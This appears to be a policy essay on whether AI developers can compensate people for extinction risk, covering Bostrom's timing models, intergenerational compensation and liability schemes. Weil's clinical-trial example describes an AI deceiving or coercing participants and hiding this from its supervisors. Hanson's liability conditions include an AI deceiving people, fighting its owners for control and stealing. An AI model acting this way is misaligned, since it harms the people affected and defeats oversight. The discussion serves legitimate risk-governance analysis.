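Two features of Jones's model limit how well it applies to payment. First, it adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each time, including people born later. But if nobody were born, the same formula would describe the prospects of one person who discounts the future by 1% a year, so his limits are still a rough guide to what individuals might accept. Second, the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's own risk is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that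 many people feel these shouldn't be equivalent, and their view could lower the limits.

Giving more weight to the future through a lower discount rate can reduce or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, since a longer future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. Much of that benefit would go to people not yet born, who can't be said to have been compensated for a risk that ended before they existed.

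### Counting years of life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about human extinction, starts from the benefit that mattered most in Jones's results. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once, with a risk x of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if

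(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill her. He argues that humanity is in the same position because 170,000 people die every day, so refusing to build superintelligence isn't a safe choice for anyone now alive.

The break-even risk is sensitive to how much longer people would live and how they value distant years. The last row below applies Bostrom's discounting formula to the simple choice between launching now and never launching.

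| What success would bring | Risk at which life expectancy breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97.1% |
| 60 years instead of 40 | 33.3% |
| 60 years, each twice as good as a year now | 66.7% |
| 1,400 years, with later years discounted by 3% a year | about 44% |

An average also hides differences between people. If the project would add 20 years to every life, a man with five years left would break even at a risk of 80%, and a child with 75 years left at about 21%. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. The same pledge could therefore be a very good offer for some people and a bad one for others.

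In Bostrom's later models, developers can wait while research makes the system safer. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in the simplest of these models is 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19%. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about one person in forty would die of other causes in the meantime. In his more elaborate models, it is often best to move fast until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years before its full release, because researchers can learn most about its safety at that stage.

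Bostrom also tries a version in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. He points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. In his version the value of extra years falls only gradually, though, so the recommendations become only somewhat more cautious. Someone who cared little about anything after her hundredth birthday would accept far less risk.

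### What critics say about the count

Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves aside the value of future generations. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. These limits don't satisfy Haggstrom, who thinks in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this calculation first and postpone the one that includes future generations. Haggstrom also objects that the models account for how long and how well people live but largely ignore what they want. He expects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. He adds that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, which he would require from a solid majority of the world's population.

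Readers raised similar points in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One thought the surgery analogy had quietly replaced the patient with a planner who decides for her. Bostrom answered that a patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analyzing the trade-offs can help whoever decides. He added that he doesn't endorse the narrow focus on existing people as a complete view, but that it may be part of a better one and is worth working out on its own. Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

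The most awkward objection to using the figures as a price concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The simple model therefore rates a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to the certain killing of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous. The critic who noticed this argued that the first is even worse, because it probably leaves nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that a deliberate lottery of death may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the second plan makes outcomes far more unequal. He also said that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, although the tables in his paper are headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

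His reply about inequality is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that much of the case against ex ante justification concerns people sacrificed for others. But the pledge still doesn't compensate the dead, because none of them receives any of the extra life, whether they are 97% of humanity or all of it.

### Compensation or a different justification

A patient who dies in an operation that gave her a good chance of recovery is like the holder of a losing lottery ticket. Her prospects and her consent can justify the operation, but the chance of recovery doesn't compensate her for dying.

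If Finkelstein is right that risk is itself a harm, the pledge could still compensate survivors for having borne the risk, though it would not compensate anyone for death. On Perry's view, it would be a gift to people who had lost nothing.

A developer may answer that if everyone's prospects are better, it hardly matters whether the benefits are called compensation. That is reasonable for many decisions. Parents agree to risky treatment for a child because it gives her the best chance, and they don't first ask who would compensate her if it failed. But a developer who gives this answer is no longer claiming that the victims will have been compensated. The developer then has to defend taking the risk, including the probabilities, the size of the potential benefit and the company's right to take the risk on other people's behalf.

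### Compared with what

The size of the benefit depends on what would happen without the project. Bostrom's simple model compares launching now with never launching, which gives the developer credit for every later cure. Soares doubts that a company should get that much credit, since a safer group might offer the same gains a little later.

Suppose, using Bostrom's figures, that the company could launch now with a 10% risk of extinction, and a rival could deliver the same 1,400-year lives two years later with a 5% risk. Launching now gives the average person 0.9 × 1,400, or 1,260 expected years. Waiting for the rival gives about 1,267, even after allowing for people who die in the meantime. The company could truthfully say that it offers people 1,220 more expected years than a world without superintelligence, but they would be about seven years worse off than if it had let the rival launch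 instead. If the rival needed five years instead of two, waiting would give only about 1,178 years, and launching now would be better.

The baseline for compensation is also how people would otherwise have fared, so a developer can't count benefits as compensation if people would have had them anyway. But the rival may not succeed, and a company in a close race may honestly believe that no safer developer is coming.

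### A gamble that someone else chose

The heart patient can refuse the operation without making a mathematical mistake. In Jones's table, someone with γ close to 1 would accept a 35% risk of extinction for fast growth, while someone with γ at 2 would accept no more than 4.9%. The two may agree about every fact but differ in how much additional wealth would mean to them, and an outsider can't settle that by checking their arithmetic. If each could choose separately, the first could take the gamble and the second could decline, but because the risk is shared, both must face the same one.

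When people haven't chosen the gamble, the developer has to guess how they would weigh it, and it has reasons to guess in the gamble's favor. Bostrom mentions that some people may want to hurry superintelligence for profit, influence or glory. Even without such motives, wanting to survive may lead a developer to accept too much risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own lives should be willing to accept more risk.

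A developer could reduce the problem by assuming that everyone is as cautious as the most cautious people in the model. The project in the test case would then pass easily, since the lowest limit in Jones's table is 1.9%. It would fail at a 5% risk unless it also lengthened people's lives, and no company can yet show that its system would do that.

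## Whether future or past generations can be compensated

### How one generation pays another

People who lived long before the project starts, and people who might live long after, also have something at stake. Governments often harm people who are not yet born, and some try to leave them something in return. Norway, for example, invests much of its income from oil and gas in a fund meant to benefit later generations as well as the present one. Norwegians born in 2100 will have less oil left to extract, but they will inherit shares and buildings bought with the proceeds.

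Payments to the distant future can be very cheap. Suppose a store of nuclear waste will do $1 million of damage in 200 years. If investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, the present generation can cover the damage by investing about $58 now.

Some economists use the lower cost of compensating later harms to defend a social discount rate, which gives a harm less weight the further in the future it lies. Parfit replies in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* that a later harm matters just as much and is only cheaper to compensate. He imagines a policy that will cause some children to be born with genetic deformities, for which a certain sum would be adequate compensation. If the government won't pay, perhaps because nobody will be able to tell which deformities the policy caused, it doesn't matter how little paying would have cost. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen repeated this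 point in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992).

The Kaldor-Hicks test has the same gap, because it doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers. Kysar (2007) thinks faith in later money transfers encourages officials to believe cost-benefit analysis can settle almost any dilemma without openly moral judgements.

Even compensation that reaches its recipients may be a poor substitute for what was lost. In *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* (1997), the political philosopher Brian Barry imagined people who are quite content to walk on artificial grass among plastic trees and listen to electronic birds. He thought something awful would still have happened to them. If he is right, a generation that destroys the natural world can't make up for it just by leaving more machinery.

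### A bequest with no heirs

Climate damage and the payment for it can reach the same people. A woman born in 2200 into a hotter world can also use the sea walls and vaccines that her ancestors left her. Extinction would leave no one to receive the payment. Suppose the company in the test case puts $1 trillion in trust for people born after 2100. In 999 cases out of 1,000, they exist and collect the money although the project did them no harm, and in the remaining case nobody inherits it.

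A disaster that killed 80% of humanity would leave 1.6 billion survivors, and their descendants could use seeds, medicines and technical manuals that the company had stored for them. These might compensate them for only a little of what they had lost. Extinction leaves no descendants to compensate, so Barry's question about which substitutes are good enough doesn't come up.

### The non-identity problem

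Even when later generations exist, it is hard to say whether earlier decisions have harmed them. Suppose a government burns its coal instead of conserving it, and cheap power draws workers to new towns, where they meet their partners. Two centuries later, their descendant Ana has a life worth living in a country that is poorer and hotter because of the policy. If the government had conserved the coal, her ancestors would never have met and she would not exist, so the policy hasn't left her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

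Parfit made this difficulty, the non-identity problem, famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It complicates compensation because W, how well Ana's life would have gone without the policy, is undefined. Nobody can therefore calculate W − H or say how much would fully compensate her.

Philosophers have tried to get around this by changing the baseline. Lukas Meyer has defended a threshold, on which an act harms a person if it causes her life to fall below a decent minimum. Ana could then be owed enough to bring her up to that minimum. Another approach compares what the people of 2200, whoever they are, inherit with what they should inherit. Either baseline would allow payments for climate damage but not for extinction, because both require someone alive in 2200 who has too little.

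### Whether the never-born lose anything

Suppose the project in the test case can't kill anyone but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making everyone sterile. If that happened, 8 billion people would live on, and the company could pay them for the children they couldn't have and for help in old age, which would compensate many of them at least partially. But humanity would still die out in a little over a century, and nothing paid to the last generation would benefit the people who would have come after it.

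Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote what Bostrom calls a conservative estimate of humanity's potential, at least 10 quadrillion future lives. That is more than a million for each person now alive. If each future life were valued at about $2.4 million, the average in the worldwide bill for the test case, a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing them all would cost roughly 200,000 years of world output.

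The main obstacle to paying this bill, more than its size, is that there is either no loss to compensate or no one to receive the payment. If only people who exist at some time can be harmed, the never-born are not victims and have no claim to compensation. If extinction is bad because a valuable future is lost, the loss may well be as large as Bostrom's figure suggests, but it doesn't belong to anyone who could be owed payment.

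One answer is that existence is itself a benefit. The philosophers Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, think that creating a person with a good life is good for her, even though it isn't better for her than never existing. They point out that most people think it is wrong to create a miserable child because the life would be bad for the child. It would be strange to accept this and deny that a happy life can be good for someone.

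Their other argument concerns people like Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed orders during a Cold War false alarm and may have prevented a nuclear war. Many people now alive would never have been born if that war had happened, so he did not make them better off than they would otherwise have been. Yet they are grateful to him, and their gratitude doesn't seem mistaken. Kaczmarek and Beard allow that someone might explain the gratitude by saying that peace was good without being good for anyone in particular, but they don't find this explanation appealing.

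Even if they are right that Ana benefits from existing, it doesn't follow that she would have lost anything by not existing, because there would have been no Ana to lose it. In an earlier article, *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek went further and objected to the assumption that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to exist. Melinda Roberts defends a position between these, which she calls variabilism. She holds that a person who would have been happy does suffer a loss by never being created, but that the loss has no moral weight. A similar loss to someone who exists would count in full.

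Anyone who thinks merely possible people have claims has to say which of them do. A couple could conceive any of billions of different children, but most couples have only a few. Nearly all possible people will never exist, however long humanity survives, so if each had a claim to be born, every generation would fail almost all of them. A more sensible version of the view is that only people who would have been born without the catastrophe have claims.

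That would leave a definite group of claimants, even if nobody could name them, but no way to pay them. The company might store frozen embryos and build machines to raise the children after everyone else had died. These children could inherit money, but then humanity would not be extinct. They would also be different children from the ones the catastrophe had prevented, so those with the claim would still receive nothing.

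### Trustees and humanity as a whole

The law already allows someone to hold property for people who don't exist yet. A grandmother can leave a house in trust for her future grandchildren, and a trustee will look after it until they are born. In the 1980s the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss argued that each generation similarly holds the earth in trust for later ones. A company could likewise pay compensation to a trustee who acts for everyone its project might prevent from being born.

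The trustee could sign for the money and invest it, but she would not be the one compensated. If the grandmother never has any grandchildren, the house normally goes to whoever is next in line under the trust, or back to the grandmother or her estate. Keeping the roof in good repair in the meantime would not have benefited grandchildren who never existed.

A conscientious trustee might decide that her beneficiaries most need to be born. She would then spend the money on preventing extinction, or go to court to stop the project. This could be the best possible use of the money, and it would make extinction less likely, but it wouldn't compensate anyone if extinction still happened.

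Perhaps the loss belongs to humanity itself. *'Humanity'* questions whether most people, when pressed, think humanity is simply all the humans now living, and compares it to a corporate entity independent of its parts. A university can receive damages for a fire that happened before any of its present students arrived. But humanity, unlike a university, would not outlive all its members.

Humanity could still be paid in advance, as the woman in the earlier example was. If it makes sense to say that humanity is well or badly off, ten years of generous spending on science and music might make its existence go slightly better. P would then be greater than H. Full compensation is harder to imagine, because it would have to make up for everything humanity might have done over the following thousands or millions of years.

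A developer could argue that if the never-born have no claims, it owes them nothing and its compensation scheme can ignore them. This seems correct, but it weakens the compensation test as evidence that a project does more good than harm. If nobody has a claim for the loss of the future, the developer could satisfy every claimant without accounting for what may be the largest harm.

### Debts to people who made sacrifices

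Kaczmarek and Beard argued in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that even if every living person freely agreed that humanity should die out, the decision would wrong earlier generations, because many people gave up their lives or livelihoods for the good of posterity. Nobody alive would have a complaint, so if the never-born can't complain either, earlier generations seem to be the only people the decision could wrong.

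Their argument begins with a man called Jeff, who is dying and needs a new liver. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his own, although he has no duty to do so and it will shorten his life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people feel that he has wronged Michael. Kaczmarek and Beard explain this with what they call the Unfinished Business Account:

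1. Someone makes a great sacrifice that she has no duty to make.
2. She reasonably believes that it will allow someone else to achieve a greater good.
3. If the beneficiary then fails to promote that good, he wrongs her.

Extinction would waste past sacrifices on a far larger scale than Jeff did. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also thinks the argument assumes, without support, that existing can be a benefit.

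Part of Finneron-Burns's criticism concerns Kaczmarek and Beard's claim that a person who makes a sacrifice entrusts the beneficiary with a duty to make the most of it. She replies that trust requires an agreement, and the living have never agreed to anything with their ancestors. If someone gives his neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will save it for their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen instead, she thinks they haven't betrayed him. Kaczmarek and Beard think they have, because he trusted them to respond to moral reasons, which doesn't require a promise. But they add that the neighbours may be justified, since giving up the kitchen might be too much to ask.

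They also hold that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, rather than simply worthwhile or not. How strong a duty it creates depends on how much difference the beneficiary can make and how great a burden that would be for him. They don't claim that anyone has a duty to create happy people for those people's own sake. Good future lives matter to their argument because past people made sacrifices to bring them about.

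This last reply seems fair, and it makes the argument useful to people who deny that the never-born have claims. The weaker step is the assumption that people who made particular sacrifices made them for humanity's survival. A doctor who risked her life in an epidemic may have wanted to save her patients and their children, without thinking about people in the year 5000.

Even if extinction wrongs the dead, it may not leave them worse off, and compensation would have to make up for their being worse off. Whether it does depends on whether events after people die can be good or bad for them. If they can, some of the dead would lose more than others. Doctors had eradicated smallpox by 1980, so even if the project killed everyone in 2036, their work would already have protected people for more than half a century. The sacrifice of a soldier who died last year to protect her country's children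 would have protected them for far less time.

The company could try to compensate these people before starting the project by advancing the causes they suffered for. It might finish the campaign against polio, for instance, so that the health workers killed while vaccinating children would have died for a cause that succeeded. This could make their sacrifices more worthwhile than if extinction came before polio was eradicated. But the vaccinated children would die in the extinction too. And compensating the dead would not compensate the 8 billion people alive now, just as a thief who repays one of his victims still owes the others.

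Kaczmarek and Beard accept that nobody has to make a greater sacrifice for a benefactor than the benefactor made. This limit might excuse a patient whose only hope is a cure the project could produce. It would hardly excuse the company's shareholders, who would be giving up some profit out of respect for people who gave up their lives.

### What makes extinction wrong

Everyone now alive will die whether or not the project goes ahead. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon, and that the key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. How much of the badness of extinction a payment could address depends partly on why it matters that others survive.

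In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct and sorts ethical views into three groups. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Further-loss views add that something else is lost once nobody is left. Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better for humanity than continuing to exist, although most of their supporters, such as David Benatar, oppose killing people to bring it about.

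Finneron-Burns defends an equivalence view in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She is a contractualist, so she looks for objections that individuals could reasonably raise. People can object to dying early, to physical pain and to the distress of knowing what is coming, but not on behalf of the never-born or of civilisation as such. On this view, compensation covers the right losses, since they all fall on people who are alive beforehand. But an advance payment for a 1-in-1,000 risk makes up for only a tiny part of those losses.

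Parfit held a further-loss view. He thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only killing everyone would end a history that might otherwise continue for a very long time. Many who agree with him think that more happy lives make the world better.

Johann Frick considers this reason for preserving humanity in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) and contrasts it with the idea that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake. He also discusses the common intuition that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Broome calls this neutrality greedy because it seems able to cancel real harms. If someone creates a happy child and injures a neighbour, the overall result ought to be bad, but theories that treat the child's existence as neutral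 can imply that the overall result is neutral too.

Final value, or value for its own sake, doesn't depend on the number of lives. Frick imagines a species in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. If humanity survived this way, it would lack the history, traditions and family ties that make it valuable. A great painting can also have final value, but when someone burns it, the insurer pays the owner rather than the painting, and humanity has no owner to pay.

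Samuel Scheffler argues that more of the loss falls on people who are alive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live out their normal lives but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks many people would lose interest in what they are doing. There would be little point in starting cancer research that would take decades, and perhaps less point than there is now in writing novels or having children. He concludes that people's present activities depend more than they realise on the assumption that others will come after them.

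These people would still be alive and could accept money, but it wouldn't help much if the things they wanted to spend it on had lost their meaning. In the test case, most would probably carry on as before, since the chance of survival is 999 in 1,000. If the project killed them without warning, they would never feel the loss that Scheffler describes.

| View | What extinction takes besides the lives of the living | Who bears this loss | What a payment could do |
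|---|---|---|---|
| Finneron-Burns | Nothing that makes it more wrong | No one | Nothing more is owed |
| Parfit | A long and valuable future | No one who ever exists | Nothing |
| Frick | Something valuable for its own sake | Humanity, if anyone | At most, enrich its last years |
| Scheffler | The future that gives present activities much of their point | The living, if they know what is coming | A little, before the event |
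| Kaczmarek and Beard | Some of the worth of past sacrifices | The dead | A little, before the event, if the dead can benefit |

### What the public thinks

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues tested this by asking people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

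Other participants answered altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A third version reminded people that humanity could recover from the smaller disaster and have a long future, and a fourth described that future as better than today "in every conceivable way". After exclusions, mostly for unfinished answers or failed attention checks, the samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

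| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first answer. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The sterilisation result supports this less firmly than the others, because the rise among Americans, from 19% to 29%, was not statistically significant. Compared with the plain version, the last version changed the quality of the future and also added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. This addition may account for some of the increase.

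The percentages also leave out everyone who didn't give the expected ranking, including 34 of the 99 Oxford students who answered the plain question.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, answers averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Most of these people evidently didn't need to firmly believe that creating happy lives is good to think that extinction would be bad.

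The studies with American and Oxford samples replicated the British one. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, later asked whether extinction would be bad, without repeating the comparison with a disaster that kills 80%. In two American samples, 69% and 66% said yes, as did 70% in a Chinese sample. These figures are a little lower than the earlier 78%, but Coleman and colleagues also let people answer "neither good nor bad", and between 21% and 27% did.

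On average, their participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one but tended to think both would be bad. From a list of reasons, they most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Only the last is clearly a harm to people who could have received a payment. The list may have prompted some of these answers, though, as the reminder about the long term did in the earlier experiments.

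## Charging developers when the victims cannot be paid

A government could make the developer bear the expected cost of the extinction risk instead of trying to compensate the victims. The developer would then have a reason to build a safer system, or not build one, and the money could go to anyone. In the test case, the scheme succeeds if the company weighs the risk as heavily as if it owned everything the project could destroy.

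### Debts too large to collect

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if he can't pay what a court orders. A driver who has only $5,000 loses all of it whether he wrecks a parked car or burns down a shopping centre, so the threat of a lawsuit gives him no reason to take extra care near the shopping centre.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, applies this to AI in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion risks causing a $200 billion catastrophe and can buy one of three levels of safety. The table shows the costs if the developer must pay for any harm it causes but can't lose more than it owns.

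| Safety level | Price | Risk left | Developer's expected payout | Developer's total cost | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

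The developer does best with basic safety, although society would be far better off with the comprehensive level. In the extreme case of extinction, nobody would be left to collect, so the expected payout is zero at every safety level, and a developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy even the basic one.

The developer's managers would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. Weil told Filan that this reason is orders of magnitude too weak. He considers a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion a good bet for a company but a bad one for everyone else. Whether it is bad for everyone else depends on the value placed on a life. On the income-based world estimate used earlier, the risk has an expected cost of $19 billion, less than the expected profit of $50 billion. If every life is valued at the American rate, the expected cost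 is $114 billion. Neither figure includes future generations.

### Strict liability, insurance and near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes changing tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than broken contracts. His proposal has three main parts.

Weil would begin with strict liability. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must show that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution. Weil thinks this will often be impossible with AI, because nobody yet knows how to build a reliably safe system, so nobody can name the precaution the company missed. The law already makes an exception for abnormally dangerous activities. In Weil's examples, people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger have to pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were. He wants courts to treat training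 and deploying advanced AI the same way.

Legislatures would then require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for systems that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer who dismisses the risk of extinction would still have to persuade a cautious underwriter to insure the system. According to *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), a company that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough money to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy its system.

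Insurers would still charge almost nothing to cover extinction itself, so Weil also relies on punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, usually to punish outrageous conduct. He would make them available after any near miss, when an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse. Courts could then make the developer pay for the catastrophe it risked, which they could not do after extinction.

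His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When it can't recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants fall ill and suffer $100,000 of harm each, so the company owes them $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

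### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general rule for dividing the money:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect on, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or deployed the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
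- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the company's conduct.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the catastrophe. If precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, CP is $100,000 and CT is $10 million. All the participants suffered the same kind of injury, so EP/EA is 1, and S is $2 billion × 0.01, or $20 million.

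The last term matters when a system causes several kinds of harm. Suppose the same system also overcharged hospitals by $10 million through ordinary billing errors, for which EP is 0.2. CT rises to $20 million and EA falls to 0.6. Each participant in the trial now receives about $16.7 million, and the hospitals share about $333 million. The total is still $2 billion, but more of it goes to the people injured by the dangerous fault.

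The meaning of CT affects how much a developer can expect to pay. Weil defines it as expected harm but then describes estimating it as mostly finding out how much harm the system has done. If the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, the actual harm is ten times the expected harm. If CT is the actual $10 million, the company pays $2 billion one time in ten, an average of $200 million, or a tenth of N. If CT is the expected $1 million, the company pays the full $2 billion on average, but when the trial goes wrong, each participant receives $200 million and the company must find $20 billion at once.

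### Applying it to the test case

In the test case, N is $19 trillion on the world estimate. If the project first caused a near miss like the clinical trial, each of the hundred participants would be owed $190 billion. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue couldn't pay even one of them.

The lawsuit that was supposed to avoid the judgment-proof problem therefore has the same problem. Weil told Filan that an award would be too big to collect if the risk of catastrophe had been 50%, but he expected cases with risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. When the catastrophe is extinction, the award would be too big to collect across most of that range. A company that could pay $1 trillion could cover N only if the risk was below about 1 in 19,000. At $10 billion, which Weil gave as the usual limit of current insurance policies, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 1.9 million.

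Weil could answer that compulsory insurance makes the size of the award less of a problem. If the law required cover for $19 trillion, no insurer could provide it and the company couldn't deploy its system, which may be the right outcome. But the scheme would effectively be a ban, and its success would depend on officials setting the required cover high enough. If they required only $10 billion, a company's owners would lose everything after a near miss whether they had risked extinction at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10, so they would have little financial reason to prefer the lower risk.

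The value of N also raises a legal problem. Most American states don't count the loss of life itself as a loss to the victim, so the damages for a quick and painless extinction would logically be zero. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would accept that result, but he would like state legislatures to change the rule.

### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler formula in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control of it. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and he wanted a policy that would work tolerably well whether the danger was large or small. He thinks that for every such disaster there would probably be many near misses, so owners who had to pay for near misses would also take care to avoid the disaster. Like Weil, he would use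 strict liability and require insurance. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier above 1. N has a different meaning from the one in Weil's formula. It counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it had a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
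- its owners monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property from others.

Hanson doesn't set values for M and F. The clinical trial might meet three of the eight conditions: agency, deception and poor monitoring. If M is $1 million and F is 3, the damages would then be $11 million × 3³, or $297 million. Meeting a fourth condition would raise them to $891 million, and meeting all eight would raise them to about $72 billion.

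A jury could use this formula without estimating the probability of extinction, so a 1-in-1,000 risk and a 1-in-a-million risk could lead to the same award. Hanson wanted to give judges and juries less discretion, but Weil doubts that he succeeded. Several of the conditions are matters of degree. If a system was only partly self-improving, for example, a jury would have to decide whether to triple the award. Weil also sees no reason to weight every condition equally.

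Hanson's formula has one advantage over Weil's because it includes M. If an incident met three conditions but hurt nobody, H would be zero and damages would still be $27 million. Under Weil's formula, a plaintiff with no loss receives nothing. But somebody would still need the right to sue over a harmless escape.

### Trout's state insurer

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong. A government agency would insure every company that trains AI models above a certain size. Participation would be mandatory, and each company would pay a risk-based fee for every training run.

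To estimate the risk, the agency would regularly survey experts, including the developers. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 10% of their colleagues to put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and 30% do, the people who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, respondents maximize their expected payment by answering honestly, as long as they believe enough others will too. The agency could also pay them without waiting to see whether extinction occurs, unlike with a bet on extinction.

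Developers would have a reason to report low risks. Trout suggests making the rewards for honesty much larger, or leaving out each developer's own answers when the agency sets that developer's fee. Under the second method, a developer could still give high estimates to raise its rivals' fees, so independent experts would have to be a large majority.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors. Usually, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result to get the project's total funding. A single contribution of $1 million gets no extra money, but four contributions of $250,000 raise the total to $4 million. Without the government's money, each company might wait for its rivals to pay for research that all of them could use.

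In the test case, a fee equal to the expected loss would again be $19 trillion, and the company would have to pay it before training the system. Trout recommends basing the fee on the amount of computing used in training. If the agency considered nothing else, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same fee for the same amount of computing. Trout finds a similar fault in the American scheme for nuclear power, which set fees by a plant's maximum output and so gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely.

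| | Weil | Hanson | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer pays | After a near miss | After a near miss | Before each training run |
| Who or what sets the amount | A jury's estimate of the expected catastrophe | The harm done and eight conditions | A survey of experts |
| Who gets the money | Mainly the plaintiffs | The victims, with most of the extra going to a wider group | The state, then partly safety researchers |

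### If no near miss comes first

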